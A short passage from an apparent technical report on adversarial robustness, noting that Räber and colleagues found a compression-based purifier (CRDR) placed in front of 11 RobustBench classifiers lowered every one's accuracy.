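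Räber and colleagues found the same with compression. Adding the realistic version of CRDR in front of 11 leading RobustBench models lowered the accuracy of every one. A robust classifier is probably already insensitive to much of what the purifier removes, so purification discards useful detail with little benefit.
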